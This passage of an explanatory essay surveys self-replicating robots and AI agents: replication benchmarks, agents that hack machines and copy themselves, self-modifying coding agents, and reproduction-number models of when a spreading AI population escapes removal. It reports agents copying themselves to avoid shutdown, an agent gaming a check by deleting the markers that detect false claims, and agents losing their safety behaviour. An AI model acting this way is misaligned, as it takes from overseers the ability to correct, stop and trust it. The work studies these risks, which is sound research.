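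*Self-evolving Embodied AI* also concludes that no system yet has software and hardware that keep improving each other in a closed loop. It distinguishes reconfiguration, which rearranges or swaps parts within an existing design, from transformation, which creates a new kind of body. Recent machines can reconfigure. The M4 robot, for example, can use the same limbs as wheels, legs, hands or thrusters, and the drones in a 2025 project called FlexiFly attach different sensors and tools under software guidance. Transformation remains largely unrealised, partly because a new kind of hardware may take so long to design, make and test.

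### Which combinations are missing

| System | Learning | Physical self-modification | Sensorimotor interaction | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipson and Pollack's printed robots (2000) | No | No | No sensors | Only in simulation |
| Self-copying cubes (2005) | No | No | Very little; mostly set movements | Identical copies, nothing inherited |
| Self-modelling robot (2006) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
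| Mother robot's children (2015) | No | No | No sensors | Inherited designs, but the children cannot build |
| Autonomous Robot Evolution (2019) | Planned, during infancy | No | Yes | Inherited designs, but a facility does the building |
| Frog-cell clusters (2021) | Not shown | No | They move, but nobody has shown them adjusting to results | Copies, but the improved shape is not inherited |
| Truss Links (2024) | No | Yes, with a person steering | No; a person watches and steers | One robot helps assemble another; nothing inherited |

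None of these machines has all four abilities, and none reproduces in the full sense of building offspring that differ, pass on their differences and can build offspring of their own. The cubes made copies that could build, but the copies had nothing to inherit. The mother robot passed on a great deal to its offspring, but they couldn't build anything. Combining inheritance with the ability to build would require a robot that can build varied bodies, including some with the tools for building, from a description that it also copies.

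The separate results make a robot that combines these abilities more believable than it was in von Neumann's day. They don't show that one can be built, because solving one problem often makes another harder. For example, a gripper and a supply of glue make a robot heavier, so its parent must be stronger to lift it. The mother robot could be large and complicated because its children did not have to be like it, but a robot that builds its own kind must be able to assemble a robot while remaining simple enough to be assembled by one.

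### The last few per cent

Even a robot that could assemble any design would need parts. Apart from the frog-cell clusters, all the machines in the table relied on human industry for their most complicated components, so their closure, the share of their own needs they could supply, was close to zero. The self-copying cubes copied only their arrangement. Making a new cube would have required copper, magnets, plastic, a processor and the factories that produce them.

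The best-known plan for a machine with high closure came from a 1980 NASA summer study. The team outlined a factory that would arrive on the Moon as a "seed" of about 100 tonnes, mine and refine lunar soil, and build a copy of itself in about a year. They estimated that such a factory, which nobody has built, could supply 90 to 96% of its own needs. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

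If the percentages refer to mass, each new factory would need between 4 and 10 tonnes of parts from Earth. If every factory built one copy a year, one factory would become 1,024 after ten years, and people would have shipped roughly 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes of parts. This would be an efficient way to build, since the factories would weigh over 100,000 tonnes in total. The need for parts from Earth would also let people stop the process, because growth would end soon after the shipments did.

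RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer started developing at the University of Bath in 2005, is an example of partial closure. An early RepRap could print roughly half of its own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. The owner bought the motors, electronics, metal rods and heated nozzle, and assembled the machine by hand. People improved the design and shared their changes, so RepRaps came to differ and good features spread, but people chose which versions to build. RepRap is therefore a breeder scenario in which the machine makes some of the parts. It needs people to reproduce, much as Butler's red clover needs bees.

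A percentage can also mislead. A 10-kilogram robot that can make everything except 50 grams of electronics has 99.5% closure by mass, yet it cannot make a single working copy on its own. The important questions are whether anything essential is missing and how hard it is to get.

Three kinds of part are especially hard:

- **Computer chips** need extremely pure silicon and patterns far finer than any ordinary tool can cut. A chip factory is much larger and more complicated than the robots its chips control.
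- **Motors** need insulated copper wire, magnets and bearings, all made to close tolerances. A printed plastic gear can be slightly rough and still turn, but a motor with a badly placed magnet may jam.
- **Batteries** need purified chemicals in thin, even layers, sealed against air and moisture. They also wear out, so a population of robots would need a continuing supply just to stay the same size.

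Eiben and colleagues note that no 3D printer can produce a complete working robot with a processor, battery, sensors and actuators, but they think this obstacle is temporary. Nitschke and Eiben mention the hypothesis that printers will be able to make motors, processors and sensors within the coming decade. Such printers would help a great deal, but they would not be enough for robots to reproduce themselves. The printed processor would have to be good enough to run the printer, and the printer would still need cartridges of refined metals and chemicals.

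Motors and electronics would be the most valuable parts for a self-reproducing system to be able to make. *How to Build a Biological Machine* treats every robotic machine as an arrangement of electric motors with electronic control. A digger, a lathe and a robot arm differ mainly in how their motors are connected, so a system that could make motors and electronics would have much of what it needed to make all three.

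If robots can't make their own parts, the supply of parts limits their population, however fast they can build. A warehouse with 10,000 controller chips, for example, could supply 2,000 robots that need five each. A population that started with one robot and doubled every month would reach that limit in 11 months. Evolution might produce a robot that needed only four chips, which would raise the limit to 2,500.

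The weak point in this reassurance is that robots could take parts from other machines. Wyder and colleagues see this as a benefit, since robots that absorb one another's parts could keep going without human repair crews. Their robotic links can use only other links. But cars, phones and appliances contain an enormous number of motors, chips and batteries, and a robot that could remove and reuse them would not need a chip factory, though it would still depend on human industry for the parts. Reusing them would be difficult because they come in thousands of incompatible types, while von Neumann's floating machine had only about a dozen types to work with.

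### Factories as the unit that reproduces

Requiring one robot to build another may be stricter than necessary. Worker ants usually don't reproduce, but their colonies do, and natural selection has still shaped the workers. Similarly, a factory could contain thousands of specialised machines, none able to copy itself, and still build a second factory. This was the plan in the NASA study, and it fits Butler's idea that a group of different machines might reproduce together.

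*AutoFac* (Nitschke and Howard, 2021) proposes a factory that evolves robots for places where people cannot easily go, such as asteroids and the deep sea. It would arrive with a stock of materials and a general mission, such as looking for minerals. It would study its surroundings, evolve suitable robots in simulation, build them and send them out. Returning robots would bring back data and materials, and the factory would recycle their bodies into the next generation. Nitschke and Howard think the factory might run for decades without human intervention. Nobody has built one, and they acknowledge that some of the technologies it needs still require significant advances.

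It is hard to decide whether AutoFac would be a breeder scenario. People would set the mission, but the factory would choose the tasks and the measures of success, and the robots would have to survive to be useful. Nitschke and Howard place it between evolution towards a fixed goal and evolution driven by survival alone, but closer to the second. However, the robots could reproduce only through one factory, so they would have no offspring if it broke down or ran out of power.

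If factories built other factories, a variant that copied itself sooner or used fewer imported parts could spread through the population of factories. A factory has advantages over a single robot as the reproducing unit because it can hold heavy equipment and make many kinds of part, and its products do not have to carry the tools that made them. It can also include a mine, a refinery and a chip plant, which makes high closure much easier to imagine.

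Evolution among factories would also be slow. At the lunar factory's pace of one generation a year, the rare quick variant from the earlier example would need about 73 years to become the majority. For most of that time the population would be small, so an accident could wipe out a promising variant. A factory's site, power supply and deliveries would also be far easier to find than a small robot. Evolution among factories therefore looks like a much slower danger than evolution among programs. A factory's designers, or its own planning software, could create a quicker danger by deliberately improving it from one copy to the next.

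Human industry as a whole already makes all its own parts and has been expanding for two centuries, but people fill almost every role in it. Each factory that runs without staff shifts some of the work of reproducing industry from people to machines, even if no single factory can copy itself. Testing only for a self-copying robot would miss this kind of progress.

### Would animal-level robots be dangerous?

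Eiben and colleagues argue that evolving robots could do serious harm without human-level intelligence. Robots have bodies, and animals with modest intelligence can do a lot of damage with theirs, especially in large numbers, as ants and wasps do together what none could do alone. This argument doesn't depend on superintelligent machines, a risk many people dismiss because they doubt such machines are possible.

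The paper describes three dangers:

- **Multiplication.** Robots reproduce so fast that they use up space, energy or raw materials, like a plague of locusts.
- **Maladaptation.** Robots evolve a harmful way of doing a task that people gave them. They might pull down houses for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber.
- **Domination.** Robots become more capable or more dependable than people and start arranging human life, as a parent does for a child. Nobody need suffer physical harm, but people would lose some of their freedom to decide.

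All three stem from what the paper calls second-order engineering, in which engineers design a process that designs robots, instead of designing the robots themselves as they normally would. This gives them less influence over the result. Evolution also produces many failures for each success, and when the failures are physical machines, some may be harmful. Eiben and colleagues conclude that people should judge the risk by what the robots could evolve into as well as by the robots that exist now.

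The argument is right that intelligence is a poor measure of danger, but the comparison with locusts leaves out the closure problem. Locusts can reproduce on what they eat in a wheat field, while robots need parts, such as motors, that they can't make from wheat. Until robots can make or scavenge their most complicated parts, they will run out of components long before they run out of land or air. The danger of robots multiplying therefore depends on an advance which the locust comparison leaves out.

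Maladaptation does not require such an advance. It could arise while people are breeding the robots, like the warehouse robots' habit of hogging the chargers, and could do real damage even if the robots never built anything. It would be easier to reverse, though, because people could stop making the design. Domination hardly depends on evolution, because people might hand over decisions to any machine that made them well.

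Eiben and colleagues admit that such concerns may seem far-fetched at present. They propose keeping all reproduction inside a central facility that people can shut down, and consider it very unlikely, though conceivable, that robots would find another way to reproduce. They argue for acting early because it will probably be too late to start thinking about the problem once it appears. Current experiments give some support to this argument, since they already use centralised facilities and it is easier to keep a restriction than to add one later.

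Fumiya Iida, who helped build the mother robot, writes in an article for the World Economic Forum that evolving robots "are still, and will always be, within our expected boundaries and control". He reasons that engineers build technology piece by piece and understand how each piece works, whereas living creatures arose without a designer.

The first half of his claim is well founded. Losing control of such a system would be almost impossible, because the mother robot was bolted in place, relied on people to refill its stock of cubes, and made children that could neither sense nor build. People also took every child apart after its test.

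His reason does not justify the word "always". The same article reports that the robots' designs and movements surprised the team, so they had not been able to predict the results from understanding the pieces. Iida also sees no reason why later children could not become mothers themselves. Children that could build would not need the arm, and if they could also find their own parts, they would not need the stock of cubes. His team controlled the 2015 robots through those dependencies, and engineers would have to remove them on purpose to make a robot that reproduces by itself.

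## How far can AI programs copy and change themselves today?

A program can copy itself without building anything physical, but it needs a computer that can run the copy. A language model consists mainly of its weights, often billions of numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with access to the file that stores them can copy them exactly. A model by itself only produces text. An AI agent adds software, called scaffolding or a harness, that turns the text into actions such as running commands or opening files. To copy itself, an agent has to get both its weights and its harness working on another computer.

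### What replication tests measure

In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined a broader ability that they called autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has this ability to the extent that it can do four things on its own:

- make money, honestly or through crime
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
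- install its weights and scaffolding on new computers, and improve itself
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another

A system can meet the definition without taking its own weights from its developer, because someone else might leak or steal them. The definition covers self-replication and some closure, since a system that pays for its own computers supplies one of its own needs. It doesn't mention heredity, although a system that improved itself and then installed the improved version elsewhere would pass the improvement on.

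Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks, all of which they thought were easier than surviving and replicating in the outside world. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one of the harder ones, an agent had to trick a student volunteer into revealing a password, but it researched a different person with the same name. The models sometimes refused to continue, and the researchers overrode these refusals because they wanted to measure ability rather than willingness. They concluded that these agents were far from replicating autonomously, but that the tests could not rule it out for the next generation of models.

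In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *RepliBench*, a much larger set of tests with tasks divided into four groups.

| Group | What the agent has to do | How the best models of early 2025 did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get a model's weights out of a protected computer | Succeeded against simple security but struggled with more realistic defences |
| Replicating onto compute | Set up working copies on other computers | Struggled, especially to make copies that could copy themselves in turn |
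| Obtaining resources | Acquire money or computing power | Rented computers and handled cryptocurrency well, but failed identity checks |
| Persistence | Keep running for long periods outside human control | Struggled to set up anything robust |

Together, the groups contain 20 families of tasks. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues report in the full *RepliBench* paper that the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks.

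This scoring is lenient because an agent that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. The leniency makes sense if an agent loose on the internet could keep trying, but less so if its first failure would alert somebody.

AISI tested the parts of replication separately and does not claim that an agent able to do each part could do the whole. If replication took ten steps and an agent managed each one 90% of the time, it would complete all ten in 35% of attempts. But the scores may understate what the models could do, because some reported finishing without doing anything, or refused to continue after identifying the test as a simulation. All these results are out of date, since the models tested are more than a year old and later ones are much better at long tasks.

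### The claims from Fudan University

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process of self-replication instead of its parts. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported that agents running on two openly available models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, made working copies of themselves. The Llama agent succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine.

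In a later, larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) defined self-replication as creating a running, separate copy with the same functions, on a device the system can already access. They gave 32 systems ten trials each, and 11 succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion. The 10% figure is very uncertain because it represents one success in ten trials.

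Pan and colleagues also tested agents in harder situations. In one, an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut it down, and it copied itself without explicit instructions to do so. In others, agents coped with a target device that lacked software or disk space, or avoided a shutdown when told to. The first case is the most worrying because the agent acted unprompted. But the researchers designed the situation around the threat of shutdown, so it is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work.

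Critics objected that the basic task was easy. The agents had to move files, start programs and check that the programs responded, which is routine for any agent that can use a command line. The agents could read their own weights and did not have to break through serious defences, earn money or stay hidden. They had shown at most two of the four abilities in the 2023 definition, since they installed themselves on another device, though without improving themselves, and changed their plans when something failed.

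The criticism is fair, but it also weakens some of the more reassuring results. OpenAI and Google had reported little risk of self-replication from models that Pan and colleagues considered more capable than the ones they tested. When weaker models complete a whole task while stronger ones fail at parts of it, the result evidently depends heavily on the task and the scaffolding. A company's finding that its model cannot replicate may apply only to the set-up it tested.

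The Fudan researchers mainly used open-weights models because an agent that runs on a closed model sends its requests to the developer's servers. If the agent copies only its harness, the copy sends requests to the same servers, and the developer can stop both at once.

### Copying across computers in 2026

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety laboratory, tested agents that had to break into another computer before copying themselves there, a step the Fudan tests had left out. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) describes the result as reportedly the first demonstration of its kind. The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*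 reports that the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33%.

The conditions favoured the agents. The researchers deliberately made certain machines vulnerable and told the agents to replicate onto them, although the agents had to find the weaknesses themselves. The test therefore measured the agents' ability to replicate, not their tendency to do so without being told. During 2026 some agents did break into outside systems without permission, but in pursuit of other tasks. An agent on the open internet would have to find its own targets, and most of them would be better defended or not powerful enough to run it.

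Claude and GPT cannot read their own weights, so the researchers had them set up copies of Qwen, another company's model, instead. The 81% is the rate at which Claude produced a working copy of Qwen. It shows that Claude has the skills, but Claude did not replicate itself, and the new agent had Qwen's abilities rather than Claude's.

The Qwen agents copied themselves, and their copies could make further copies, unlike the mother robot's children and most other machines in robotics. In one run, a version with 27 billion parameters passed through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and left a working copy on each. This version succeeded in about a third of its attempts. However, the researchers had prepared every computer in the chain.

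Experts Live Science consulted were less impressed by the replication than by the speed of improvement. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the agent "a worm with a planner attached". The agent had to move a file of about 119 gigabytes, a transfer that is easy to notice on a monitored network. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, expected criminals directing such agents to cause trouble sooner than agents spreading by themselves. Both points concern present conditions, and smaller models would make the transfers harder to notice.

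In an Anthropic study from October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman considered models running on cheap household devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens, which can't all be switched off from one place. They found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. One model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested.

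Only stronger models completed the sequence, and they did so in a simplified test. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that the researchers had removed some of the security steps. One of the models that succeeded, GLM-5.2, reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, far too many for the devices, and it ran on a separate server throughout. It placed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device it reached. As in the Palisade tests with Claude, the parent and the offspring were different models.

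So none of the models that fitted on the devices could do the whole job. The Palisade experiment, in which a model of 27 billion parameters copied itself from country to country, differed mainly in its hardware. Palisade provided computers with powerful processors, while the boxes in Anthropic's experiments cost about $55 each. Fifteen of these boxes working together ran a model of similar size at 0.39 tokens per second, where a token is a word or part of one. At that speed, a plan of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes to write.

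Zhou and Freeman project that small models could match GLM-5.2's present ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The projection relies on an index of general capability, which may not track this skill. Pan and colleagues' results give some support for using the index, since they saw self-replication only in models that scored above a certain level on a general test. Even if the projection is right, a small model that matched GLM-5.2 would only have passed the simplified test. Anthropic did not try its agents against real security controls.

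In *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, the theoretical biologist alexwasburne points out that replicating programs are not new, since ordinary computer viruses have spread for decades without a data centre. He thinks the important change is that an AI model can write new code and adapt its messages to each victim, whereas a traditional virus follows its author's instructions. That flexibility could help a lineage of such programs survive in unfamiliar surroundings, but it would not by itself make the lineage evolve.

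### Agents that rewrite their own code

The best-known experiment on inherited change in AI agents is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues described in 2025. It begins with one simple coding agent in an archive and then repeats a loop:

1. A search program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring so far, but any working agent has some chance.
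2. A language model reads the records of problems the parent failed to solve and suggests one improvement to the parent's code.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code. The copy is the child.
4. The search program gives the child a set of programming problems and records its score.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

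After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun making several attempts at a problem and picking the best. The researchers also ran one version in which the agent making the changes never improved, and another in which the archive kept only the latest agent. Both did worse, so the gains depended on self-modification and on keeping a varied population.

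Each child inherited its parent's code, including earlier improvements, and agents with better scores tended to leave more offspring, which met the conditions for evolution. But people wrote the rule for choosing parents and picked the tests used for scoring, and the agents could not change either. The Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore a breeder scenario in which the breeder has automated the selection. The agents also didn't copy themselves onto new computers. The search program ran every child, much as the industrial arm built every child robot.

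In the same experiment, the researchers asked for agents that would stop falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect false claims, instead of fixing the problem. The researchers could see this because they kept a record of every change. They also ran the agents in isolation from other systems.

Agents can also change themselves without reproducing. In *Continual Harness* (2026), an agent playing Pokémon games alternates between playing and revising its harness (its instructions, notes and helper programs), without restarting the game. It needed fewer button presses than an agent with a bare harness and closed much of the gap to a harness that experts had built by hand. Natural selection can't act here because a single system is modifying its own software. But this kind of self-modification could supply variants for evolution,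 since an agent can find useful changes to its harness during a single run, and a person or a program could then copy the harness file.

Changes that agents make to themselves can make them behave worse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., ICLR 2026) examined agents that alter their own models, memories, tools or ways of organising work. One coding agent refused about 99% of harmful requests at first, but only about 54% after it had built up a memory of its past work. In another test, a customer-service agent whose records showed that refunds earned high ratings began offering refunds to people who had not asked for one.

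Nobody had rewarded either agent for becoming less safe. The refund habit, like the imaginary warehouse robot's charging habit, was a side effect of pursuing the measure of success people had set. The word "misevolve" is used loosely here, since most of these changes happened within single agents. Other agents would inherit the changes if a company copied one agent's memory to them, as it naturally might if that agent appeared to be performing well. The tests do not show how long a bad habit would last once customers and managers started to complain.

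### AI that helps to build its successor

Changing a harness does not change the underlying model. Building a new model requires a large training run and extensive research, and AI now does much of the work on both. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025.

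Anthropic also gives each new model the same test: make a small AI training program run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

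Anthropic says people are still better than AI at choosing what to work on. To test Claude's judgement, the company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked what Claude would have done next. In 64% of them, its best model of April 2026 chose a better next step than the researcher had. Because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general.

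In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models produced the ratings behind the estimate, so it partly depends on an AI rating its own work.

Despite these figures, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Speeding up only part of a project has a limited effect on the whole. If half of the work becomes eight times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Research also has to wait for computing power and for training runs to finish. Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

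AI-led research could still change models faster than copying errors would, and it could also affect who selects them. At present a company decides which model to train next, which to release and which to withdraw. If Claude led all the research but people kept making those decisions, this would still be a breeder scenario. If people accepted whatever Claude recommended, like the warehouse manager who approves every request without reading it, they would no longer be doing the selecting themselves.

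### A language model with descendants

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asks whether language models can meet the conditions for evolution. He begins with a limitation that the replication tests tend to obscure, which is that copies of a weight file are exact. An agent that spreads by copying its weights may therefore become very numerous without producing any variation for selection to act on.

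Hintze therefore built tiny language models that reproduce by writing out a genome instead. Each model learns to write this short text, which is also a program for training a new model. As in von Neumann's design, the system both follows the genome's instructions and passes the genome on. The parent writes the genome from memory and sometimes gets a character wrong, and those errors are the mutations. The models ran in a sealed environment with no network connection. It executed every genome by the same rules and did not determine what an offspring would be.

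The first version had a genome of 1,791 characters. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each, of which 14, 15 and 14 were perfect copies. The others could not reproduce, because almost any change to the program broke it. He then added text that the computer ignores when running the program. A mutation appeared in that text, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it. So did all 20 offspring of one of them. In further experiments, selection improved the replicators, and they adapted to narrow niches.

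About 72% of the copies in that first line were perfect, which implies roughly one error in every 5,400 characters. At that rate, only about 2% of copies of a 20,000-character genome would be perfect. A longer program would therefore need a model that memorises better or a design that tolerates more errors.

Other results suggest that this kind of evolution may limit itself. Since most mutations that have an effect are harmful, selection favoured models that made fewer errors. Unlike an organism, a language model can reduce its error rate to zero, at which point its line stops evolving. In a variant where the weights served as the genome, the populations broke down, stopped changing, or adapted a little and then stalled. Artificial evolution has usually ended this way, and using language models has not yet changed that.

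Capable AI systems can write such replicators. Hintze gave nine leading models the same request, and five produced a genome whose offspring could also reproduce. Two of seven mid-sized open-weights models succeeded, and none of 18 smaller ones did. The replicators were far too small to be useful for anything else.

### The three conditions together

AI researchers have shown each of Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but in different kinds of system.

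| System | Copies that can copy themselves | Inherited differences | Effect on number of offspring | What does the selecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen agents in the Palisade tests | Yes, on prepared computers | Not shown | Not shown | No selection shown |
| Claude in the Palisade tests, GLM-5.2 in Anthropic's | No; the offspring were other models | No | No | No selection shown |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No; a search program runs each child | Yes, in the agent's code | Yes, through test scores | A rule that researchers wrote |
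| *Continual Harness* | No | No offspring | No | No selection |
| Hintze's small models | Yes, in a sealed environment | Yes | Yes | Success under rules that Hintze set |

Hintze's models are the only ones in the table that meet all three conditions and also reproduce. Like the programs in Tierra, they evolved inside a computer that people controlled. For AI agents capable enough to act in the outside world, nobody appears to have shown all three conditions together without people, or a rule people wrote, doing the selecting.

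The gap between the Qwen agents and the Darwin Gödel Machine may be narrower than it appears in the table. Live Science reports that the Palisade agents copied their prompts and harnesses along with their weights. If such an agent had improved its harness before copying itself, the copy would have inherited the improvement even if the weights had not changed. Hintze's argument that perfect copies cannot evolve applies only to the weights. It would still be unclear whether the inherited changes helped agents make more copies, and whether useful changes would keep coming if the underlying model never improved.

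Passing on changes to the model itself is harder. Hintze tested whether a real language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, could teach an offspring model from scratch. The offspring learned the genome almost perfectly but only part of what its parent knew, and the process took billions of tokens and days of computing. He considers this infeasible for a large model at present, both technically and economically. A model could reproduce with less computing by copying its weights and then giving each copy one short training run on material that it also passes on, with variations. Hintze has not tested this method.

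## When does a spreading population become impossible to stop?

The Qwen agents in the Palisade tests made a working copy in about a third of their attempts. Whether a population of such agents would grow also depends on how many attempts each one gets before it fails or someone removes it. With two attempts, each agent would leave two-thirds of a copy on average, and the population would shrink. With six attempts, each would leave an average of two copies, and the population would double every generation.

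This average is the reproduction number, *R*. If a population starts with *N* systems, the expected number after *n* generations is *N* × *R*ⁿ. After ten generations, 1,000 systems become about 350 if *R* is 0.9 and about 2,600 if *R* is 1.1. The expected number stays level only when *R* is exactly 1, so 1 is the threshold between dying out and growth.

*R* can change as a population spreads. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured *R* for an attack that jumps from the memory of one AI agent to another, and found that it fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. The study sensibly reported early and late infections separately. Every infected agent except the first catches the infection from exactly one other, so the average number of agents each one infects over a finished outbreak is always just below 1. The spread was also very uneven. The three most infectious agents passed the attack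 directly to 19, 16 and 12 others, so removing those three early would have limited the spread far more than removing three at random.

### How much removal is enough

If people remove a share *c* of the copies before they can reproduce, the average number of new copies per copy falls from *R* to *R* × (1 − *c*). This is below 1 only if *c* is greater than 1 − 1/*R*. Health officials use the same formula to calculate what share of a population they need to vaccinate.

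| *R* without removal | Share people must remove | *R* if they remove 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | More than one third | 0.15 |
| 5 | More than 80% | 0.5 |
| 20 | More than 95% | 2 |

Even if people removed 90% of systems before they made any copies, a population with an *R* of 20 would still double every generation. Removing systems later achieves much less. If systems with an *R* of 5 made their copies at a steady pace, and people removed every one halfway through its life, each would still leave 2.5 copies.

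People also have to keep up the effort until no systems remain, because any that survive could grow back. With *R* held at 0.9, a population of a million would take about 131 generations to shrink to one. That is a little over four months for programs that copy themselves daily and about 11 years for robots that take a month to copy themselves. With *R* held at 0.5, it would take only about 20 generations.

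So far, *R* has depended on population size only when targets ran out. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models agents that help one another break into computers. The whole population makes one joint attempt in each time interval, and the probability of success, *p*, rises with the number of agents. A success adds κ new agents for each existing one, and a share μ of the existing agents disappears in every interval. An agent therefore lasts 1/μ intervals on average, so *R* is κ × *p* ÷ μ.

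In one example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, but the population needs a success rate of 20% to hold steady, so *R* is 0.5. The success rate rises with the number of agents and reaches 20% at about 463, so smaller populations shrink and larger ones grow, even though no individual agent has become more capable. A laboratory that tested 16 agents could therefore wrongly conclude that 1,000 would be safe. Defenders could also benefit, because they would only have to get the population below about 463 and keep removing agents at the usual rate.

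The figure of 463 depends on an assumption about how much agents gain by working together. If the gain were half as large, the threshold would be about 13,400; if it were twice as large, about 86. The model also assumes that there are always more computers to capture and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. Crawley and Tanaka don't show that any existing population is near such a threshold. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published tests of groups on cybersecurity-related tasks used at most 16 agents.

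### How a dying lineage can escape

A population with an *R* below 1 will die out if it never changes. Researchers who study new diseases worry about such populations anyway, because a virus that spreads poorly among people might evolve to spread easily before it disappears. *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (Antia, Regoes and colleagues, 2003) showed that an increase in *R* can make this evolution much more likely even if *R* stays below 1, because the virus infects more people each time it enters the population, and each infection is another chance for a mutation that helps it spread.

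The same reasoning applies to a program that gets loose. Suppose each copy makes 0.8 further copies on average. One release then leads to an average of 4 further copies in total (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …). Suppose also that one copy in 1,000 is a variant with an *R* of 1.5, and that its descendants inherit this higher *R*.

Even the variant may die out, because its first few copies might all fail by chance. If the number of copies each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent chance events, the probability *s* that the variant's lineage survives satisfies *s* = 1 − e^(−1.5*s*), which gives *s* ≈ 0.58. The chance that one release leads to a lasting population is therefore about 4 × 0.001 × 0.58, or 0.23%. The chance that at least one of 100 releases does so is about 21%. The table gives the results for other starting values of *R*, with the variant unchanged.

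| *R* of the ordinary program | Further copies per release, on average | Chance of escape per release | Chance over 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.23% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.51% | 40% |
| 0.98 | 49 | 1.9% | 85% |

Raising the reproduction number from 0.8 to 0.98 multiplies the average number of copies by 12 but the chance of escape by only eight. The chance rises less because, near 1, a few very long chains of copies account for much of the average, and a long chain may produce several successful variants when one is enough for escape.

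These percentages depend on numbers chosen for illustration and on how unevenly the copies are distributed. Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, use a model in which the number of onward infections varies more from case to case. In that model, a strain with an *R* of 1.5 survives only a third of the time, which would lower the chance of escape in the main example from 0.23% to about 0.13%. The path to the successful variant also matters. In one of their simulations, a strain needed three changes that helped little until it had all of them, and it entered the human population 6,173 times before it took hold. Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, found that the riskiest path depends on how well the strain initially spreads.

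A long run of harmless releases does not show that later releases will be safe. Arinaminpathy and McLean compare repeated introductions of a virus to tosses of a coin that rarely lands heads. If each release had a 0.69% chance of escape, there would be a 50% chance that 100 releases in a row were harmless, but at least one escape in the next 1,000 would be almost certain.

For AI, the least certain number in the example is the one variant in 1,000. A program that copied its weights and harness exactly would produce no variants and could not escape this way. An agent that rewrote its own harness might produce them much more often. *R* can also rise without evolution, for example if a developer publishes a more capable open-weights model or companies connect more powerful processors to badly defended networks. This could happen well before a lucky change appears in an existing lineage, since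 next year's model could start with an *R* above 1.

### What would make the loss irreversible?

Smallpox had an *R* above 1 for centuries, and vaccination still eradicated it. Growth shows only that current efforts to stop a population are not enough. Loss of control becomes irreversible when the population would recover from anything people could still do to reduce it. Four conditions would push a population towards that point: dispersed copies, resistance to removal, human dependence on the hardware the copies run on, and supplies that people cannot cut off.

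Euronews (2026) notes in its report on the Palisade tests that an AI with working copies on other machines would survive the loss of any one copy. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, who thinks the time is rapidly approaching when "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

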